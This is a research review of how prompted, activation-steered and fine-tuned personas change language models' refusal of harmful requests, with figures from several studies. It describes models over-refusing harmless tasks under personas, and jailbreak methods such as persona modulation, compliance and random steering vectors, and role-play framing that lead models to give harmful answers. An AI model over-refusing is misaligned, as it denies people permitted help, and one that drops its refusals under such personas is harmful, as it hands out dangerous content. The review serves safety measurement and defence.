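# Do prompted, steered and weight-edited personas weaken refusal equally in language models?

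## What does it mean to give a model a persona, and how is a loss of refusal measured?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, the text before the next token. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. The people who build or use them often want a particular character instead of the standard helpful assistant, such as a patient tutor, a blunt reviewer or a villain for a game. A persona is a character or set of traits that someone makes a model express. Personas matter for safety because changing a model's character can also change which requests it refuses.

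### Refusal and how developers train it in

A refusal is a response that declines a request, often in a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages OpenAI uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses that meet the developer's policy. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For models such as o3, the reward on safety prompts depended on whether the model had correctly refused. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety training often leaves a model with a mechanism that identifies a request as harmful and then declines it.

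OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 to r = h × s, where h measures how helpful a response is and s measures how well it keeps to the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe response gets zero reward however helpful it is, but a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can score well. A model trained this way may respond to a risky request without refusing or doing harm, so a low refusal rate on such requests does not by itself show that its safeguards are weak.

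Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as a missing tool or an unclear request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that their internal representations differ, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing capabilities. Here, "loss of refusal" refers only to harmful requests.

### Three ways to induce a persona

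Persona studies often use the Big Five, the traits by which psychologists commonly describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 25 personas by setting these traits to high, moderate or low. One persona combines high conscientiousness with high agreeableness, and others approximate the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The scheme is convenient because an experimenter can describe the same profile in words or assemble it from numerical parts.

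An experimenter creates a prompted persona by adding text to the model's context, which leaves the weights unchanged. This text usually goes in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often does not see. Li and colleagues used descriptions of about 50 words. The experimenter can also add few-shot examples, which are sample exchanges that show how the character responds. Li and colleagues used five, all on harmless subjects.

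**A vector in the activations.** A transformer, the network design behind these models, processes text in layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Steering changes that vector while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how much of v is added. Steering does not change the text or the weights.

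The vector v usually comes from contrastive extraction. The experimenter runs the model on texts that express a trait and on texts that express its opposite, then subtracts the mean activations of one set from those of the other. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to extraversion, using five prompts in favour of each behaviour and five against it, with 20 questions per prompt. Researchers call a vector for a character trait a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set of ten, one for each pole of each Big Five trait. To build a persona with several traits, Li and colleagues add the vectors for high traits and subtract those for low ones.

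Applying the same subtraction to harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that adding this direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests too. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga. Refusal and persona can therefore both be directions in the same vector space, so pushing a model along one might affect the other.

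Bas and Novak found that as the coefficient α increases, trait expression rises, peaks at low to moderate values and then declines, while coherence falls throughout. Coefficients are also not on the same scale across studies. Li and colleagues scale each trait vector to length one and add it at several layers, whereas Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, rescale theirs to a reference length and add it at one layer. Comparing an α of 1 in one study with an α of 3 in the other therefore doesn't show which persona was stronger.

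**A change in the weights.** A weight-edited persona comes from altering the model itself:

W' = W + ΔW

W is a weight matrix before the edit, and ΔW is the weight delta. In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on examples of the character, and any weight can change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts about 131,000.

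Judging from the equations, the methods may not be interchangeable. Steering with a fixed v and α adds the same vector whatever the user asks. A weight delta adds ΔWx, where x is the input to the edited matrix, so the added vector can differ between a question about cooking and one about explosives. The effect of a prompted persona can also vary with the request, because the model processes the persona description and the request together.

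The methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it, although the application's developer usually controls the system prompt. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a training interface, through which a provider accepts examples and runs the training. Steering normally requires access to the model's internals while it runs. Zhong and Li attached hooks, small pieces of code that alter a layer's output, to two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider normally can't do that to a closed commercial model, though its provider can. Results on prompted personas are therefore relevant to nearly every deployed assistant, while results on steered personas are relevant mainly to open-weight models and to providers that steer their own models.

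### Counting refusals and counting harm

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's response to test input xᵢ, y is the harmful behaviour that the tester wants to elicit, and c is 1 if the judge finds that behaviour in the response and 0 if not. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs built to defeat safeguards. Persona studies keep it even where the "attack" is only a description of a personality.

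Both figures depend on which requests the model is given. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. Any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success under its criterion. AdvBench was the most reused dataset in the 76 papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. It is also repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of its instructions were requests for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench is broader, with 400 text behaviours and 110 that involve images, and comes with its own trained classifier. Souly and colleagues chose the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, which cover six categories, so that a good answer is specific and a person can check it.

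*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures the opposite error, refusing safe requests. It has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 unsafe ones. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on AdvBench but fail XSTest. Röttger and colleagues classify responses as full refusal, partial refusal or full compliance. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe requests with its original system prompt and 14% without it, so text in the context can change refusal rates substantially even without a persona.

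A person or a program then has to judge the responses. The simplest program searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any response without one as compliance, including polite deflections. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a language model of the same name, built at Meta, that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe against a list of harm categories. Its third version uses 14 categories, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard agrees fairly well with human raters. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), it matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and in all five disagreements it marked as compliance a response that both raters read as safe.

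StrongREJECT's scoring method grades usefulness instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the ratings for being specific and convincing each run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse and rates 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.625. Refusals and gibberish both score 0. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's rubric and the HarmBench classifier were each off by about 0.01.

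A degenerate output is a response, such as gibberish, that neither refuses nor coherently complies. Zhong and Li count a response as degenerate if it has no refusal phrase in the first 500 characters, its StrongREJECT score is not above 0.5, and Llama Guard 3 does not label it "unsafe". This test is rough because it also includes coherent but evasive answers that lack a stock refusal phrase, which may be why about a quarter of the answers from one of their models counted as degenerate before any steering.

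The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate (ASR) by more than the effect under study. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges over the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the ASR for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 3 looked like the weaker model under OpenAI's moderation tool and the stronger one under the HarmBench classifier, while human labels showed almost no difference. Larger gaps between models depend less on the judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a keyword judge and a language-model judge gave different ASRs for 79 models but ranked them in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87). A ranking of personas or methods is therefore more trustworthy than a percentage, provided the same judge scored all of them and the gaps are not tiny.

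### One set of answers, two reports

In a hypothetical persona study, a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model, first without a persona and then with one.

| Response | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 40 |
| Harmful answer | 5 | 20 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 40 |

One research team detects refusals by matching phrases and reports that the refusal rate fell from 95% to 40%, a loss of 55 points. If it counts every non-refusal as a success, it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. Another team uses a judge that looks for harmful content and reports that ASR rose from 5% to 20%, or 15 points. The change looks smaller still with StrongREJECT scores, where the average rises from 0.03 to 0.12 if each harmful answer scores 0.6. Both teams counted correctly, but the first measured how often the model still declines, and the second measured how often a user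 obtains something harmful.

The smaller number may understate the danger. It leaves out the 40 incoherent answers, but the model no longer declined those requests, and with weaker steering it might have answered some of them properly. The larger number overstates how much help the model gave, because it includes broken text. Zhong and Li reported a real case of this problem, in which over half of one steered model's responses were degenerate.

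The problem affects the three methods unequally. Bas and Novak's coherence scores averaged 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting, so a judge that only looks for refusal phrases will tend to exaggerate the harm done by steering relative to prompting. A comparison of the methods should report all three kinds of response.

### Size, persistence and transfer

All of these figures measure how far refusal falls while the persona is in force, not how long the loss lasts. Prompting and steering leave the weights unchanged, so a tester can remove the persona by deleting the system prompt or no longer adding the vector, though earlier answers may remain in the conversation and influence later ones. An edit to the weights affects every new conversation until someone undoes it. A small loss from a weight edit could therefore matter more than a large one that ends with the chat.

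A result transfers if it holds for another method too, for instance if a persona that is harmless as a prompt is also harmless as a steering vector. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs): the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each ASR must validly measure its own quantity. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Their analysis covers prompting but not attacks through weights or fine-tuning interfaces, because those need a different setup. A fair test of personas would hold the model, the requests and the judge constant, and check that each method expresses the character equally strongly.

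No study appears to have measured refusal for the same persona under all three methods. Bas and Novak set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same 50 behaviours, but they scored trait expression, coherence and relevance rather than refusal. Li and colleagues measured safety on matched personas, but only under prompting and steering. Any ranking that includes weight-edited personas therefore has to draw on separate experiments with different models, requests and judges.

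## How far does a persona in the prompt lower refusal?

In the most detailed test so far, 12 one-sentence personas in the system prompt changed three small models' refusal rates on harmful requests by about 5 to 13 percentage points on average. Eight were ordinary roles or personality traits, and four were riskier roles such as a hacker. Personas designed to obtain harmful answers have had much larger effects, at least on older models. A persona can also make a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

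### Why a description can change a refusal

A system prompt that describes a character who would answer a request makes an answer a more likely continuation of the text. If the request is harmful, safety training still makes the model more likely to refuse. The outcome depends on which influence is stronger, so a model with the same persona may refuse one harmful request and answer another.

Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, recorded the activations of three open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests without a persona, at the last token before the response begins. The difference between the two averages gives an axis from harmless to harmful, similar to the refusal direction. Cao then added different traits to the system prompt and measured how far each one moved the harmful requests along that axis. Most traits moved them toward the harmless end. The shifts also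 had much in common, since four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of their variance in each model.

Role-play jailbreaks don't always follow this pattern. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that role-play text added a component that pointed partly away from the refusal direction in non-transformer models, but partly along it in transformers. A persona can also take effect after the response has started. Strengthening refusal at the prompt cut the attack's success rate by about half, to 30%, but the model could still begin to refuse, then return to character and give a harmful answer. A judge that checked only for an opening refusal would have missed these harmful answers.

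Safety training can also stop a model from taking on the persona properly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) ranks models by how well they play villains and finds that general chat ability is a poor predictor of this. GLM-4.6 ranked first as a villain but tenth on a general chat leaderboard. The mismatch was greatest for models known for strong safety training, such as Anthropic's Claude family, and the paper describes models playing scheming characters as impulsive and crudely aggressive. The benchmark measures acting rather than refusal, but a model that keeps refusing under a villain prompt may be playing the villain badly.

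### Personas designed to obtain compliance

Some experimenters choose a persona because it makes a model answer harmful requests. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 generated personas suited to particular kinds of misuse. These personas raised the share of GPT-4's completions that a judge labelled harmful from 0.23% to 42.5%. With the same prompts, the share was 61.0% for Claude 2 and 35.9% for Vicuna.

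Those figures reflect both the search for an effective persona and the effect of using one. They are relevant to a developer worried about deliberate attacks, but they don't measure how refusal changes when a company gives its assistant a blunt or cheerful manner. Jailbreak studies often pool role-play with other tricks, such as instructions to ignore the rules, which makes the persona's own effect harder to isolate.

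### Ordinary roles and traits

Cao's test comes closer to ordinary use. It has 15 one-sentence traits, of which five are professional roles, such as a paediatrician or a librarian, five are personality traits, such as agreeableness or boldness, and five are "adversarial" roles, such as a hacker or a character in a crime novel. The adversarial roles include no explicit instruction to ignore safety rules, but one is an AI without restrictions, which is close to an instruction to comply.

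Cao used 12 of these traits for the main results and held back three to test whether the findings generalised. The models responded to up to 200 requests from each of four harmful and four harmless datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified every response as refusal or compliance, with no separate category for degenerate output. A response to a harmful request counted as compliance only if it provided usable harmful content, so the refusal rate is closer to one minus the attack success rate (ASR) than to a count of stock refusal phrases.

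Cao summarises the effect with trait-induced deviation:

TID = (1/|T|) Σ |R(τ) − R(τ₀)|

R(τ) is the refusal rate with trait τ, R(τ₀) is the rate without a trait, and |T| is the number of traits. Because the formula uses absolute differences, TID measures how much traits change the refusal rate in either direction, not how much they lower it. If one trait lowers refusal by 10 points and another raises it by 10, TID is 10 even though the average refusal rate has not changed. A second measure, the flip rate, is the share of individual decisions that change when a trait is added.

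| Model | Requests | Refusal without a trait | TID (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 71.4% | 6.4 | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless | 14.0% | 6.9 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful | 93.9% | 4.5 | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmless | 22.0% | 13.1 | 21.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Harmful | 77.0% | 12.7 | 18.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Harmless | 25.4% | 11.8 | 20.3% |

The averages don't show whether the traits raised or lowered refusal, but one dataset does. Without a trait, Gemma refused 99 of 100 direct malicious instructions, so its refusal rate could rise by at most one point. Its TID on that set was 13.7, so the traits lowered refusal by about 12 to 14 points on average. These requests contained little or no role-play of their own, so a jailbreak already in the request can't explain the drop.

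Personality traits can matter as much as adversarial roles on a given request. In an example from Cao, a prompt asked Llama for a persuasive article falsely describing how the Korean War began. Llama refused without a trait and under all four professional roles, but complied under all four adversarial roles and all four personality traits, including conscientiousness and empathy. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration. Cao reports that all three persona families shifted refusal, but the table's averages pool them, so we can't tell from the averages how much of the change came from the adversarial roles.

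*Persistent Personas?* (2025) also found that, at the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without one. The difference on harmful requests shrank as the conversation went on. The 25 Big Five personas that Li and colleagues tested are also ordinary descriptions of this kind.

### Training a model to keep its decisions stable

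Cao also tried to remove the effect with a method called trait-invariant safety tuning, which gives the model a request together with a trait and trains it to respond more as the original model would to the request alone. Including harmless requests matters because the model could otherwise become stable across traits by refusing everything.

The most successful version adjusts only the part of the activation that varies most between traits:

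loss = ‖(h(x, τ) − h₀(x, τ₀))Uᵀ‖² / ‖h₀(x, τ₀)‖²

Here h(x, τ) is the activation of the model being trained for request x with trait τ, h₀(x, τ₀) is the original model's activation for the same request without a trait, and U holds the four main directions of trait variation. Changes outside those four directions add nothing to the loss, so in principle the model can keep the character's style. Cao trained a LoRA adapter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, pairing each with one of the 12 traits at random.

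On harmful requests, TID fell to 2.6 points for Llama, 0.9 for Qwen and 2.2 for Gemma. The models also refused more of these requests without a trait, with the largest rise in Gemma, from 77.0% to 91.8%. False refusals without a trait rose by 1.5 points for Llama and 1 point for Qwen, and fell slightly for Gemma. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed within half a point of the original models' scores. The training also cut TID by more than half in every model for the three traits that Cao had held back.

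As a control, Cao used four random directions on Llama. TID fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, compared with 2.6 for the chosen directions, and false refusals rose from 14% to 22%. The choice of directions therefore mattered, but some of the gain came from this kind of training in general. Cao measured refusal and general ability, but not whether the trained models still expressed their traits, so refusal may have become stable partly because the personas became weaker.

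### Personas that raise refusal

A persona can also raise refusal when the prompt describes a cautious character. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models a "safety monitor" persona, and refusal rose on all three sets of harmful requests they tested. The largest gain was on JailbreakBench, a set built for testing jailbreaks, where a long description of the monitor raised refusal from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest description added 8.9 points, about half as much.

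With Hu and colleagues' persona prompt, the model still failed to refuse 29% of the requests, so their result doesn't support their conclusion that a persona prompt is the most effective way to manage jailbreak risk. The prompt describes a safety monitor, which is close to an instruction to refuse, so the character itself may have contributed little to the gain. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) is less optimistic about the approach, citing early work in which negative personas made models much more toxic while positive ones gave only limited protection.

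The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Both refused 0% of the harmful requests under every persona. This training included no safety data, and Hu and colleagues argue that it destroyed the models' original refusal behaviour and that a prompt can only strengthen behaviour that survives in the weights.

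### False refusal of harmless requests

Higher refusal is not always an improvement, because models with personas sometimes refuse harmless tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open-weight models. On average, models with a persona refused 1.4% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of requests to rate a text's politeness and 14.7% of requests to rate its offensiveness.

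The averages hide large differences between models. Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of requests to rate offensiveness when given a persona, but it already refused about 75% without one. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.3% with a persona and none without. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less, and Llama-3.2-3B almost never did, but Gemma's second generation had more false refusals than its first.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged across models and tasks, they were 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect biases in safety training, but they also argue that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task explains much of the variation. Their phrase-matching method adds some uncertainty because it also counts as refusals responses in which a model says it is an AI without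 personal opinions. In those cases the model is declining to play the persona rather than judging the request unsafe.

Cao's results suggest that newer small models still have the problem. In one example, Llama-3.2-3B with no trait explained how a researcher could lawfully seek access to classified government documents, but it refused under nine of the 12 traits, including all four professional roles.

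### What is known about current frontier models

No published test appears to isolate the effect of a prompted persona on refusal in a current frontier model. Cao's models are recent but small, and those Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested are older and mostly small. The percentages from these two studies should not be taken as estimates for the largest commercial systems.

Developers do publish results for jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, with the production safeguards switched off. Attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Neither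 document gives separate figures for attacks that use a persona, so the overall improvement could hide a remaining weakness to personas.

Anthropic's results suggest that system prompts and role-play still affect refusal. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 in tests but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with and without the claude.ai system prompt, which includes safety instructions. With that prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model assisted fell from 3.7% to 1.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. The figures with the prompt come only from runs in which the model reasoned before answering, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

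The same system card says that the remaining failures in several areas were concentrated in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. In those cases, Opus 5 was more likely to write content that it might have declined had the harmful intent been clearer. Anthropic doesn't report a failure rate for such requests. These requests also differ from a persona in the system prompt, because a user can ask for a fictional scene without giving the model a character to play.

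## How far does steering toward a persona lower refusal?

Steering toward a compliant persona cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in one small model and from 69.0% to 31.9% in another. Ordinary personas in the system prompt had much smaller effects, but the compliant persona was unusual because its description came close to an instruction not to refuse. Steering vectors for other traits, such as openness or sycophancy, have usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, and some made models safer.

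### Steering toward a compliant persona

Zhong and Li steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models responded to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They added the vector for a compliant persona at layer 20 and kept a standard helpful-assistant system prompt. They classified each response as refusal, harmful compliance or degenerate output.

| Model | Condition | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Degenerate output |
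|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Compliant persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Compliant persona | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

When steered, Llama refused only 5 of the 313 harmful requests, but more than half of its responses were degenerate. Both steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently. The degenerate output therefore seems to come from combining steering with a harmful request, though Zhong and Li did not investigate why.

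The 42.2% figure may also overstate the harm. A response counted as harmful compliance if either of two judges flagged it, and nearly all the flags came from Llama Guard 3. Llama's average StrongREJECT score was 0.07, so no more than about 44 of the 132 responses in this category could have scored above 0.5. A third judge, GPT-4o, rated how much harmful information each response leaked on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means generic background and 2 means at least one useful detail. Llama's average rose from 0.05 to 0.61. Zhong and Li cut off every response at 150 tokens, which left little room for detail and may have kept these scores low.

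Under steering, Qwen still refused almost a third of the requests, but its leakage score rose from 0.32 to 0.99. Steering reduced refusal more in the other model, but that model gave away less harmful information.

### Removing the persona direction again

To check that the persona direction was responsible, Zhong and Li steered the models and then removed that direction from the activations:

h' = h − ⟨h, v̂⟩v̂

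Here v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v̂⟩ is the amount of h that lies along it. The subtraction deletes that part of h and leaves the rest unchanged. The control removes a random direction in the same way. If removing the persona direction restores refusal but removing a random one doesn't, the recovery can't be explained by removal alone.

| Direction removed during steering | Refusal, Llama | Refusal, Qwen |
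|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona, at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona, at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random, at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery at layer 20 looks decisive, but the design almost guarantees it. Steering adds the vector at layer 20, and the projection removes it at the same layer, before any later layer can respond:

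(h + αv) − ⟨h + αv, v̂⟩v̂ = h − ⟨h, v̂⟩v̂

The steering term αv cancels out, leaving the model's ordinary activation minus any part that already lay along the persona direction. The 96.8% therefore shows that Llama can refuse normally without that direction, but it is little evidence of how steering suppressed refusal. The failure at layer 18 is equally predictable, because steering adds the vector two layers later.

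The result at layer 22, where the random control was also run, is more informative because the model had by then processed the steered activations through two more layers. Removing the persona direction there still restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, compared with 1.6% for the random direction, so most of the effect still depended on the persona direction. Removal at layer 24 recovered only about half of Llama's lost refusal, which suggests that the later layers had begun to turn the steering into other changes.

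### Where steering blocks refusal

Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal but fails to express it. Besides the projection test, they cite an experiment that added the refusal direction back at different depths. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona vector is applied, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5%. Qwen refused 23.0% of requests with the early addition and about 70% with either late one, which is close to its rate without steering.

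These results fit their conclusion, but the experiment's design partly guarantees it. Steering at layer 20 leaves the earlier layers unchanged while the model reads a request, so any refusal signal that forms in them must be intact. The experiment shows that steering at layer 20 is enough to stop refusal, but not that a prompted persona acts there, since a prompt can affect the model from the first layer. Cao found that traits in the system prompt mostly moved harmful requests toward the harmless end of an internal axis, which suggests that prompted personas may also change how the model represents the request.

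The judges' scores also conflict for the early addition. Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of Llama's responses unsafe, so 95.8% counted as harmful compliance. Yet the average scores were only 0.01 out of 3 for leakage and 0.008 on StrongREJECT, so the responses can hardly have contained much harmful information. Zhong and Li's statement that early addition can worsen harmful compliance rests on Llama Guard's labels, which the other scores contradict.

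### Is a compliant persona just non-refusal?

One objection to the main result is that it is close to true by definition, because a "compliant" persona is a model that doesn't refuse. The way Zhong and Li extracted the vector supports this objection. They used eight system prompts that encourage the trait and eight that discourage it, each paired with 15 questions. The encouraging prompts describe an expert who answers in full, and one explicitly rules out refusals. The discouraging prompts tell the model to withhold information, deflect or refuse. Zhong and Li's sample question asks for facts without warnings or caveats. The difference between the two sets of activations is therefore partly a contrast between answering and refusing.

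Zhong and Li argue in their defence that the compliant vector does not simply point away from refusal. They measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which would be 1 if the two pointed the same way, 0 if they were perpendicular and −1 if they were opposite. The similarity was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Comparisons with a random direction all came out within 0.045 of zero, so the compliant vector does point partly away from refusal, but it is far from the exact opposite.

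This answers only part of the objection. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, while the compliant vector comes from comparing instructions to give an answer with instructions to withhold one. A model could use one direction to represent whether a request is harmful and another to determine whether it answers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. Two vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular even though both concern refusal.

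Personas whose descriptions never mention answering or refusing would make a better test. Zhong and Li extracted vectors for eight such traits, including evil, callous, nurturing and patient, and showed that these vectors changed the hostility and emotional attunement of a model's responses in the expected directions. But they measured refusal only for the compliant vector. That vector had a similarity of just 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen with the "assistant axis", a direction that separates the default assistant from role-played characters, so by this measure steering moved the models very little toward or away from their usual character. The experiment is better evidence about a general willingness to answer than about personas in the ordinary sense.

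### Would any disturbance do?

As a control, Zhong and Li removed a random direction from a steered model. They did not steer with a random vector of the same size, so their results don't show whether adding any vector that large at layer 20 would have stopped the models from refusing.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in 1,000 random directions and gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With steering, 4.6% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% of those from Qwen2.5-7B were harmful. The steering was moderate in strength, and Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%. The judge counted incoherent text as safe, so the harmful response rates exclude it. A human check of 100 responses that the judge had marked as harmful confirmed 94.

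Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the 4.6% for random steering is far below the 42.2% for the compliant persona. The gap suggests that the direction matters, but the teams used different requests, judges and scales for steering strength. Stronger random steering can lower refusal further. On a single request about bomb-making, the average for Llama reached 18% at the highest strength, above the range of 1% to 13% in the abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel*.

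The pattern of refusal failures is better evidence that the compliant vector differs from random ones. Random vectors broke refusal on scattered requests, and one that worked on a request in one category of harm rarely worked on a request in another. The compliant vector suppressed refusal on nearly all 313 requests in Llama. Testing a random vector of the same size with the same judges would show how much of that effect was specific to compliance.

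Directions with a recognisable but harmless meaning can also break refusal. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into parts that often correspond to single concepts. Steering Llama with these features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time overall, the same rate as random directions applied at a different layer. 817 of the features produced a harmful answer to at least one of 100 requests, and the most potent did so for 35. The most effective features had labels such as "brand identity", which a developer checking for dangerous settings would probably approve.

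In some of these cases, the model began with a disclaimer or called its answer fictional, then provided the harmful content. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with the refusal direction, so steering with them did not simply move the model's activations against that direction.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same problem with vectors that developers might use to make a model more useful. Vectors learned from harmless data for purposes such as making a model more compliant or having it write in JSON (a structured data format) weakened refusal and substantially increased jailbreak success. The compliance vector is open to the same objection as Zhong and Li's, but formatting has no obvious connection with refusal. According to the paper, refusal weakened because steering made the model less likely to open with a refusal phrase and moved its internal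 representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones.

### Steering toward other traits

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, uses traits that are closer to ordinary personas because they have no explicit link to refusal. They include sycophancy, openness, a tendency to hallucinate, opposition to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The team tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, presenting the requests both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

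On plain requests, steering changed the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. These figures average the size of the change, whether up or down, over all traits and steering strengths. Individual changes were typically below 15 points, although a "self-awareness" vector raised the ASR of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%. Steering had a much larger effect with the jailbreak templates. With one of them, the average change for the same Qwen model was 20.6 points, and across all models the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

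A trait's effect on the ASR was hard to predict from its name, and even an offensive trait could make a model more cautious. Sycophancy and openness generally raised the ASR, as one might expect of a more agreeable or adventurous character. But the vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. The anti-LGBTQ vector also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

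Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects better. Li, Fastowski and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to that direction with how quickly the ASR rose or fell as steering strength increased. With one jailbreak template, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in this rate between vectors in five of the six models. Vectors pointing away from refusal raised the ASR, and those pointing toward it lowered the ASR. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

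The team then removed the overlapping part from each vector before steering. This typically shrank the changes in ASR by only 15% to 25%, whereas ASR should have returned to its unsteered level if overlap were the whole cause. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case steering could still affect the others after one is removed. Later layers could also rebuild the removed part.

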